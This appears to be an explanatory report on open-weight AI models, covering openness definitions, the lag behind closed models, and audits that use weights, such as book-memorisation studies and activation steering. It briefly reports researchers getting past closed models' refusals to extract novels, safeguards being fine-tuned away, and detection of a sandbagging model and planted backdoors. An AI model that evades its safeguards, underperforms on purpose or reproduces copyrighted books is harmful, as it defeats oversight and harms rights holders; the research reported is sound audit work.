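# Publishing AI model weights and technical details as a basis for inspection and standards

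## What does a developer publish when it releases an AI model openly?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek is a very large mathematical function that uses billions of stored numbers to predict the next piece of a text. These numbers are called weights, or parameters. A developer chooses an architecture, which is the layout in which the numbers connect, and then runs training code that feeds the model enormous quantities of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), compare the architecture to a building's blueprint and the weights to its furniture, which determines how people use the rooms.

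Training is the expensive part of developing a model, and it produces the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable hardware and the code to run them has the working model, so some developers guard their weights closely. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download from a public site such as Hugging Face. According to *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) were open-weight in 2025.

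### Downloading a model and using it online

The weights of a closed model stay on its developer's servers. Outsiders use the model through an API, an online interface that lets their programs send requests and receive outputs. The developer can screen and log those requests, switch to a new version of the model or shut the service down. In 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) cites this episode as a warning about dependence on closed models.

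A downloaded model is a set of files. Its holder can run it offline, keep the same version for years, examine the numbers inside it as it runs, and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples, which changes its weights). The developer cannot take it back. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) base much of their case for caution on this permanence, since a user can also fine-tune away the safeguards the developer trained in.

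Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has offered the same model both closed and open. When Willison (2026) tried the model for *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* on 23 October, it was available only through Moonshot's API, with the weights promised for 4 November. For those twelve days, it was in effect a closed model for outsiders. Moonshot has a practical reason to publish its weights. Three days after it unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 in July, it ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers. Published weights would let other organisations host the model on their own machines, as Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

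Anyone can download an openly released model, but not everyone has the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so its files take up about 2.8 terabytes even at one byte per weight. Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best score on a general index falls by ten points when only models that fit on one server are counted, and by 23 when only those that fit on a single graphics chip are counted.

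A deployed AI system includes more than the model's weights. Nobel and colleagues note that it also has a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator adds to each user's request), filters on inputs and outputs, and logs of real use. A researcher who studies the downloaded model is therefore not studying quite the same system that customers of the developer's chat service use.

### The parts besides the weights

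A developer can publish or withhold each of the other parts separately. Inference code runs the finished model. Training code shows how the developer produced the weights, including the settings it chose. Training data is the text, images or other material the model learned from, which the developer has usually filtered heavily using separate code. Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights saved partway through training, and researchers can use them to trace when an ability or a fault first appeared.

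Developers also publish documentation. A technical report explains the model's design and performance, though often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the work. A model card is a short public summary of the model's intended uses, test results and limits, and a data card is the equivalent for a dataset.

A licence sets the terms for using the model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short software licence that permits almost any use. Meta set stricter terms for Llama 3.1. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate agreement, and a use policy lists forbidden purposes. Such terms may not restrain users in practice. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

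Data is the part developers are most reluctant to publish. Mistral, a French company, declined to describe the data behind its open-weight model Mistral 7B, citing competition. Nobel and colleagues add a legal motive, since publishing a dataset makes copyright suits more likely.

Releases fall roughly into four levels.

| Level | What the developer publishes | What an outsider can see | Examples |
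|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Access through an app or API, usually with some documents | The model's outputs, and whatever the developer chooses to write about it | Claude, Gemini |
| Open-weight | The final weights, a licence, and usually a model card or report | The model's internal workings and its response to any test, but not how the developer made it | Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM |
| Open source | The weights, the code for training and data processing, and a detailed description of the data | How the developer built the model and what kinds of data went in, though not always the data itself | T5 |
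| Fully auditable | All of the above, plus the training data, intermediate checkpoints and training logs | The whole path from raw data to finished weights | OLMo, Amber |

The boundaries between these levels are loose. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, places Nvidia's Nemotron models between the second and third levels because Nvidia releases much but not all of the training data. Lambert also counts the data itself as part of "open source", which would nearly merge the last two rows. People who have tried to define the term disagree mainly about whether it should include the data.

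### Two attempts at a definition

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use the system for any purpose without asking, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. These four freedoms come from free software, where they depend on access to the source code. For a trained model the Initiative asks for more:

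- **Parameters:** the weights, on terms that the Initiative approves.
- **Code:** everything used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data.
- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Data information means a complete description of all the data, covering where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list where others can get the parts that are public or for sale. A developer that calls only its weights "open source" has the same obligations.

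*The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), from the Linux Foundation's AI branch, LF AI & Data, divides a model into 17 components and sorts releases into three classes according to which components the developer publishes. Class III, "Open Model", includes the architecture, the final weights, test results, a technical report, a model card and a data card. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the evaluation data and the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them and the intermediate checkpoints. In every class, all components except the datasets must carry open licences.

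The framework and the Open Source AI Definition differ on whether a developer must release its datasets. To qualify for the framework's Class I, a developer must release them, but may do so under any licence, including ordinary copyright. The Definition lets a developer withhold data it cannot lawfully share, provided it describes the data in full. The Open Source Initiative's checklist for reviewers presents the Definition as a threshold across the framework's classes, but its requirements do not follow the order of those classes. The Initiative requires data-processing code, which the framework requires only for Class I, yet treats evaluation code and even the model card as optional. A model released without a model card could therefore meet the Definition in full and still not qualify for any of the framework's classes.

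In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative explains why an open source AI release may leave out some of the training data. Hospitals cannot publish patient records. Laws that permit training on a text often forbid sharing it, and material in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. The Initiative believes that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Given a good description of one hospital's data, another hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The Initiative also reports that its volunteer working groups considered the training and processing code more important than the data for modifying a system. Opponents reply that without the data nobody can fully reproduce a model or vouch for its security.

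The Initiative's reasoning is fairly persuasive for someone who wants to modify a model, but weaker for someone who wants to check one, because a description of the data is the developer's own account and can't be confirmed without the data. The Initiative seems to recognize this to some extent, since its *Answers* state that developers must share openly reusable training data, whereas the definition's text requires only a description and a list. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) takes Class I as its standard but would accept a thoroughly documented and auditable account in place of the data, which is a weaker requirement than the specification's.

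### The complaint about the label

Few well-known models meet either of the stricter tests. When volunteers tried out the Initiative's definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, and Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. The Initiative says these results are not certifications. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data information the definition requires. Mozilla's page lists the ten points of the Initiative's older definition for software, which has no data clause, so it is a little unclear exactly which standard Mozilla used, but the finding fits the rest of the evidence.

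Developers still use the term "open source". Critics call this openwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* (Osborne, 2025) applies the word to licences that don't meet the open source definition, and lists the scarcity of published code and datasets as a further problem. Nobel and colleagues use it for both problems and prefer to call Llama "non-proprietary". James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, says a release of weights alone is "open distribution", not "an open model".

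The Linux Foundation's framework has drawn the same criticism. In the Initiative's forum thread *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, a participant objected that Class III requires no training code or data and so amounts to a description of Llama. That is about right for the components, but Class III also requires licence terms that allow unrestricted use, which Meta's do not. The label also has legal consequences, because the EU exempts some models under a "free and open source licence" from part of its AI rules and applies its own test of what counts.

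### From release to standard

Outsiders use published material for inspection, which means any examination of a model or its records by someone outside the team that built it. An audit is a narrower kind of inspection, in which the auditor checks a stated claim, such as a test score in a model card, against evidence and reports a conclusion. Which audits are possible depends on what the developer publishes. If the developer withholds the test questions and the code that marked the answers, an outsider with the weights can run other tests but cannot properly confirm the published score.

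Inspections and published documents may contribute to standards. A formal standard is a technical rule that a recognised standards body adopts through a set procedure. A de facto standard is a format or practice that becomes the norm because most people use it. The Initiative's *Answers* contrast the programming language C, which has a formal standard, with Python, which became a standard through use.

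Open release could influence how other countries handle AI in several steps. A developer releases a model, outsiders inspect it, their findings or the release's own formats become a standard, and governments or companies abroad adopt that standard. Any of these steps can fail. Millions of people may download a model that hardly anyone inspects. Two countries may write similar rules because they face the same problem, even if neither learned anything from the other's models. Evidence for one step is therefore not evidence for the next, and a model's popularity is weak evidence for any step after its release.

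### Which open-weight models lead, and how far they trail

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models: Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM). According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Lambert lists a different group of developers, including the research organisations EleutherAI and Ai2, as publishing data and code as well as weights.

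People usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a general-ability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323 points, 177 days behind. These lags grow daily until somebody releases a better open model. On the day its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, compared with 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 71 for Llama 3.1 405B at their own releases.

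Other measurements give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported a lag of four to seven months on its own tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

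How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. One plausible reason is that developers can train towards questions they can see. If so, the gap on unfamiliar work is closer to eight to ten months. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make their real lead even longer.

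## What can an outsider test with the weights but not through an online service?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, but outsiders can test them in ways that ordinary APIs don't support. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued that rigorous audits depend on such tests. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models only sent in prompts and read the replies. The paper distinguishes several levels of access, using terms from software testing.

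| Access | What the tester has | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts in, replies out | Test questions and attempts to provoke a failure |
| Grey-box | Some internal information too, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Searches for failures that use this information as a guide |
| White-box | The whole model | All of the above, plus reading and changing the model's internals, fine-tuning it, and calculating which inputs are most likely to make it fail |

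Nobody can try every possible input, so a tester who can only send prompts and read replies (black-box access) can find a fault but can't show that none exists. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to suit the user's politics. Comparing its replies to conservative and liberal users covers only the cases the auditor thought of. With the weights (white-box access), the auditor can also train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics. That is better evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers than a list of replies would be, although a better classifier might have succeeded.

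*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and measure how the system behaves in practice. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access. Researchers have since published findings from both black-box tests and tests that use the weights, sometimes on the same books or political topics, so we can now check what the weights added.

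### The exact probability of a text

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position it calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary. An online service then picks one token, usually with some randomness, and typically shows the user only that token. Someone with the weights can read all the probabilities.

This makes it possible to calculate how likely a model is to produce any given passage:

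1. Choose a text and split it into an opening and the passage that follows. Researchers commonly use 50 tokens for each, or about 37 words.
2. Run the whole text through the model once. At each position the model calculates its probabilities from the true text so far, whatever it would have written itself.
3. Read off the probability of the token that actually comes next.
4. Multiply the 50 probabilities for the passage: p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

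If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it would reproduce the whole passage with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, the probability falls to about 0.005, or one in 200, and at 0.5 it is less than one in a quadrillion.

Someone who can only sample replies would need roughly 200 tries on average to see the 0.9 passage once. The chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires about 580 tries. With the weights, a single run gives the answer in all three cases, including the one that sampling would never reveal.

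Providers differ in how many token probabilities their APIs return, as Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) show in *Beyond Indistinguishability*. OpenAI's API for GPT-4 and Google's for Gemini gave probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and Microsoft's Azure service gave five. The APIs for GPT-5 and Claude gave none. With 20, a tester could in principle go through a passage one token at a time and look up each token's probability. If the true next token isn't on the list, the tester learns only that its probability was low. If the API returns no probabilities, the tester has to estimate them by sampling repeatedly and counting the results.

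### How much of a book is in the weights

Exact probabilities have been most useful in research on memorisation. A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode the passage closely enough to make the exact wording unusually likely. Extraction, a narrower concept, means getting the model to output the passage. Both matter in the many copyright lawsuits over AI training.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training. They drew half the sample at random and chose the rest, including popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

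For each book, the researchers took a window of 100 tokens, calculated the probability that the model would produce the last 50 given the first 50, then moved ten characters forward and repeated the process. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 windows. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took 394 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day).

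Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, was a striking exception. Extracted passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and 43% of the book lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, was below 0.4% in every model. Models of similar size also differed on the same book: Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek's V1 67B and 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B.

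Averages conceal all this. In a random sample of passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6%.

The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to generate all of *Harry Potter* from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most likely ones, and supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped. The result scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Beam search requires more control over the model than chat APIs usually give.

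Two controls suggest that the method detected memorisation and not just predictable prose. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books. When the team tested it on one, only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, passed the threshold. The team also tested Llama models on four books published after the models were trained, and only copyright notices and popular quotes passed.

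The 0.1% threshold was deliberately cautious. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) looked for the lowest probability that still indicates memorisation. They paired each book with one that the same author published after the model was trained, and removed the newer book's quotations from older works. They then used the highest probability that the model gave any remaining passage of the newer book as the threshold for the older one. For *The Da Vinci Code*, this threshold was about 10⁻²¹.

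By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but a user could expect to get only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 queries per passage. A passage that only just qualifies as memorised would take about 3 × 10²¹ queries to produce, which is nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second. The evidence is weakest for passages near this threshold, but 55.6% of the book still qualified when the researchers required a probability 100,000 times higher.

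### The same question put to closed models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four closed models in August and September 2025. They had no access to probabilities. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact runs of at least 100 words. Two of the models refused at first, and the researchers had to get past their safeguards. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* varied widely:

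| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests | Refused at first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them, and most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. But the testers did not need the weights to show that a commercial model can reproduce nearly all of a copyrighted novel.

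The GPT-4.1 result is harder to interpret because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so the 4% may reflect its safeguards more than what it had memorised. Ahmed and colleagues found that starting from other chapters could produce different memorised text, and that GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one. With the weights, a tester could have calculated the probability of every passage, whether or not the model refused to write it.

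Some providers also let customers fine-tune closed models through an API. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced parts of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, reportedly up to 85–90% of a book.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes that figure. The coverage measure counts any five-word match anywhere in the book and pools matches from 100 attempts per excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries that could give away the wording. Cooper, a co-author of the other memorisation studies described here, accepts that the longest matches, hundreds of words long, were genuine.

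Cooper's objection to short matches is well supported. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from afterwards. With 10-token passages, the model reproduced 7.54% of the older text but also about 1.84% of the newer text, which it could not have seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore just predictable text. With 50-token passages, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Having the weights would not in itself have fixed the disputed coverage figure, because the study that produced it mainly needed longer matches and a control book, and both are possible through an API.

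Courts have not settled whether memorised text matters if nobody can extract it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect copyright law to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. If they are right, the 12.3% figure for *The Da Vinci Code* matters more than the 68.5%, and tests through an API may be enough. But a German court held in a case against OpenAI that memorisation inside a model can itself infringe copyright. Ahmed and colleagues noted that the ruling was under appeal. If other courts follow it, claimants will have a reason to ask for exact probabilities.

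### Reading and changing activations

As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token and passes it to the next. These numbers are called activations. The weights stay fixed, but the activations change with every text. A typical test has three steps:

1. Run the model on many texts and record the activations at one or more layers.
2. Look for a pattern, often called a feature, that appears with a particular topic or behaviour.
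3. Strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model is writing, which researchers call steering, and see whether the output changes.

The last step matters because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it. The usual APIs don't allow any of these steps, so through them an outsider can only ask the model questions and look for signs of the behaviour in its answers.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies this approach to political censorship in two released Chinese models. The method uses fine-tuning to align two models' activations, then ranks prompts by the remaining mismatch. Prompts that trigger a hidden behaviour should rank highest, so the tester can look for it without reading the models' answers. The study measures mismatch by the angle and by the distance between activations, and scores each ranking on a scale where 1 is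 perfect.

| Model | Hidden behaviour | Score by angle | Score by distance | Score of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Gemma 2 model that deliberately underperforms | Poor answers to multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 | Censorship of political topics | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek | Censorship of political topics | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The method worked well on the Gemma model but much less well on censorship. For Qwen2.5, prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out from harmless prompts by four to five standard deviations. For DeepSeek, they stood out by 0.9 to 1.8, below the two that researchers usually look for. Both models gave a weaker signal than any of the test models with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off.

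A simpler method found clearer signs of censorship in DeepSeek. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 displays before it answers with the answer itself. For the 99 most frequently censored topics, it counts how many keywords from the prompt appear in each. In nearly all cases, the reasoning contained significantly more of these keywords than the answer, so the answers were omitting sensitive points that appeared in the reasoning. This method requires only a service that displays the model's reasoning.

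The comparison isn't entirely fair because the activation method had the harder task of picking sensitive topics out of a mixed pool, while the keyword count started from a list of censored ones. The output text also can't show where in the model the suppression happens. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* attributes it to filtering or training that acts between the reasoning and the answer, but testing that explanation would require examining the model's internals.

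### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers often release several versions of a model, such as one from before safety training and one from after. If the versions share an architecture, an outsider can subtract one set of weights from the other to see which layers changed. To see what the changes did, the outsider can run the same texts through both versions and look for the largest differences in probabilities or activations. Researchers also compare weights to find out whether one developer built on another's model.

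An outsider using an API can compare two versions of a model only by sending both the same prompts and comparing the replies, and only while the provider still offers both. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app, less than three months after Ahmed and colleagues finished testing it. Meta's early Llama weights are still available, so Cooper and colleagues could compare several generations. At a probability threshold of 1%, coverage of *Harry Potter* rose from 25% in Llama 1 65B to 91% in Llama 3.1 70B. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor who has the weights from before and after a developer fixes a fault can better judge whether the fix worked.

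Models with different architectures are harder to compare because their activations, the numbers they compute internally, don't correspond directly. A crosscoder is a smaller network that learns to describe both models' activations using one set of features. Features that only one model uses are clues to how the two differ.

With this method, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies one feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and another for American exceptionalism. The researchers tested each feature by strengthening it and asking the model about other countries. The model always brought up the "Communist Party" when the first was strengthened, even when asked about a controversy elsewhere, and always brought up American exceptionalism when the second was. The features therefore represent something more specific than general propaganda or national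 pride.

Nobody had to guess in advance that these features existed, which is an advantage over testing with a list of questions. But strengthening a feature far enough can push a model towards a topic it would rarely raise unprompted, so steering is better evidence of what a feature represents than of how often it shapes the model's answers in ordinary use.

### Rerunning a test on a frozen copy

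A downloaded model doesn't change on its own, so others can repeat a test on it years later if the tester publishes the prompts, the software version and the settings used to generate text. The tester can also publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the files that changes if the files do, so that others can confirm they have the same model. The provider's filters don't affect the results, but any safeguards trained into the weights still can.

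Outsiders testing through an API have less assurance that the system stays the same. Ahmed and colleagues could specify dated versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but the names they used for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 carried no date. Even when the version is dated, the provider may change the filters around the model. The team ran their experiments within a single month because commercial systems change. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that findings should expire automatically when the system changes.

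Filters also make API results hard to explain. During long runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to documentation about its copyright protections, so the researchers knew that a filter had blocked the output. Other services may not indicate when this happens. As Casper and colleagues point out, a tester with black-box access can't study the filters separately from the model.

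Even a frozen copy of a model doesn't always give identical results. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add a series of numbers can change the last digits of the total, and different chips use different orders. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe software they wrote to force the same order on every type of chip, though it makes the calculations slower. Without it, the rounding differences hardly affect a calculated probability, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the text that follows may then be different. Calculated probabilities are therefore easier to reproduce than generated text.

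A frozen copy also lacks the filters used in the developer's service, so harmful output from the copy doesn't show that customers would see it.

### Which findings needed the weights

The findings that didn't need weights mostly concern whether something can happen at all. Ahmed and colleagues showed through APIs that closed models can reproduce books, and the keyword counts revealed omissions in DeepSeek-R1's answers. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as a white-box technique but acknowledge that some providers sell it for closed models, citing OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5.

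The weights mattered for measuring how much a model had memorised and for examining what was happening inside it. About 56% of *The Da Vinci Code* counted as memorised in Llama 3.1 70B but could not be extracted within 100,000 queries. Steering also requires access to the model's activations. The need for white-box access does not by itself justify open release, because a developer could provide either kind of access without publishing anything, for example by returning complete token probabilities or by running an auditor's tests on its own machines.

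White-box access hasn't yet solved the central problem in the original argument, how to show that a fault is absent. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* draws no conclusion from a passage that falls below the threshold, because the model may have memorised it in a way that a different prompt would reveal. The earlier study of 200 books found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when tested with 50-token openings, and nearly 80% when tested with 800-token openings.

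Open weights have also helped researchers test closed models through their APIs. Ahmed and colleagues chose most of the books for their tests from those that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, had memorised heavily. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model first.

### Hardware, skill and immature methods

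The best evidence comes from fairly small models. The largest model in the study of 200 books has 72 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has nearly forty times as many. Each experiment in that study took about three GPU-hours on average, but a larger model would need many chips working together. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 through another company's API instead of hosting it, although anyone could download the model.

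Concordia AI and Z.ai (2026) note in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical expertise, and give this as a reason why misuse is likely to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. The same barrier keeps many universities, journalists and small regulators from inspecting these models.

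Expertise is scarce even among those who can afford the hardware. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning depends on settings that developers may have spent weeks or months refining. An outsider with only the weights must work these settings out again. If a model then fails to show a harmful ability, the reason may be poor fine-tuning rather than a lack of the ability. This problem matters most for tests of what a modified model could do.

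Methods for interpreting activations are the least mature. Researchers have explained in detail how networks carry out some simple tasks, but Casper and colleagues described extending such analysis to large models as an unsolved problem. The names given to features are also interpretations. In the crosscoder study, Claude wrote the description of the American exceptionalism feature, and the researchers then checked it by steering. An auditor could reasonably use activations to decide which questions to ask a model, but the weak result for DeepSeek suggests that an activation test that finds nothing is not yet good evidence that nothing is hidden in the model.

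## Can published weights show where a model came from?

A developer can start from another company's published weights instead of training a model from scratch. Further training usually changes those weights only slightly, so anyone who has both models can compare them to check whether one was built from the other. That history is part of a model's provenance, meaning where its weights and training data came from. South Korea has had to settle such questions in public because its government supports companies that build their own models and excludes models adapted from foreign ones.

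### The accusation against Upstage

South Korea's Independent AI Foundation Model project gives selected teams graphics chips and data, and eliminates some teams at each stage. Five teams entered the first evaluation in January 2026: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. Upstage entered Solar Open 100B, an open-weight model with about 100 billion weights.

On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the start-up Sionic AI, claimed online that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Ko had compared one kind of weight in the two models, LayerNorm, and found a cosine similarity of 96.8%. If Ko was right, Upstage had broken the project's rule that teams must train their models from scratch.

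Upstage held a public session in Seoul the next day. According to Digital Today, about 70 people from industry and government attended, and about 2,000 watched the live stream at the same time. Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, showed training logs and checkpoints and argued that LayerNorm weights look alike in most language models.

Kim also answered claims about the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Solar's vocabulary has 196,000 tokens and the other model's has about 150,000. The two vocabularies share about 80,000 tokens, or 41% of Solar's, but Kim said related tokenizers usually overlap by more than 70%. As for the code, Kim said Upstage had used parts of an open source codebase from Hugging Face, as the licence allows, and had since corrected the attribution.

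Ko apologised and accepted that the similarity of these values was not enough to show that the models shared weights. The apology came on 3 January according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, or 2 January according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*.

### Why the two models looked 97% alike

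To keep each layer's activations in a steady range, the model divides them by their typical size and then multiplies each one by a learned number, called a LayerNorm weight. Solar and GLM-4.5-Air both have two sets of 4,096 LayerNorm weights in each layer. The weights start at 1, and training changes them, but they mostly stay positive.

Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures how closely their directions agree:

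cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two arrows in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Lists of positive numbers all point in roughly the same direction, so their cosine similarity is high even when their ups and downs are unrelated. For example, let a = (0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2) and b = (0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2). You can't predict whether an entry of b is high or low from the matching entry of a. But the products of matching entries add up to 4 and each list's squared length is 4.16, so the similarity is 4/4.16, or about 0.96.

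The same thing happens with longer lists. Suppose two unrelated lists each have n entries with mean m and spread (standard deviation) s:

1. The products add up to about n × m², because the deviations from the mean roughly cancel.
2. Each squared length is about n × (m² + s²).
3. Dividing the first by the second gives a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + (s/m)²).

If the spread is 0.18 of the mean, the formula gives 0.97, about what Ko reported. The similarity can be this high even though Solar's multipliers average only 0.3 to 0.4 and GLM's about 1, because cosine similarity ignores overall scale.

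Subtracting each list's mean before comparing the lists removes the effect, and the result is the Pearson correlation. In the small example, the products of the deviations are 0.04, −0.04, −0.04 and 0.04, which add up to zero.

### Sionic's second analysis

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeats the comparison with this correction and adds two models as controls. INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, so it shows what results to expect from a derived model. Microsoft developed the other control, Phi-3.5-MoE, independently of the other models.

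| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar had a higher cosine similarity to Microsoft's unrelated model than to the model it was allegedly derived from. The correlation clearly separated the one derived pair from the rest.

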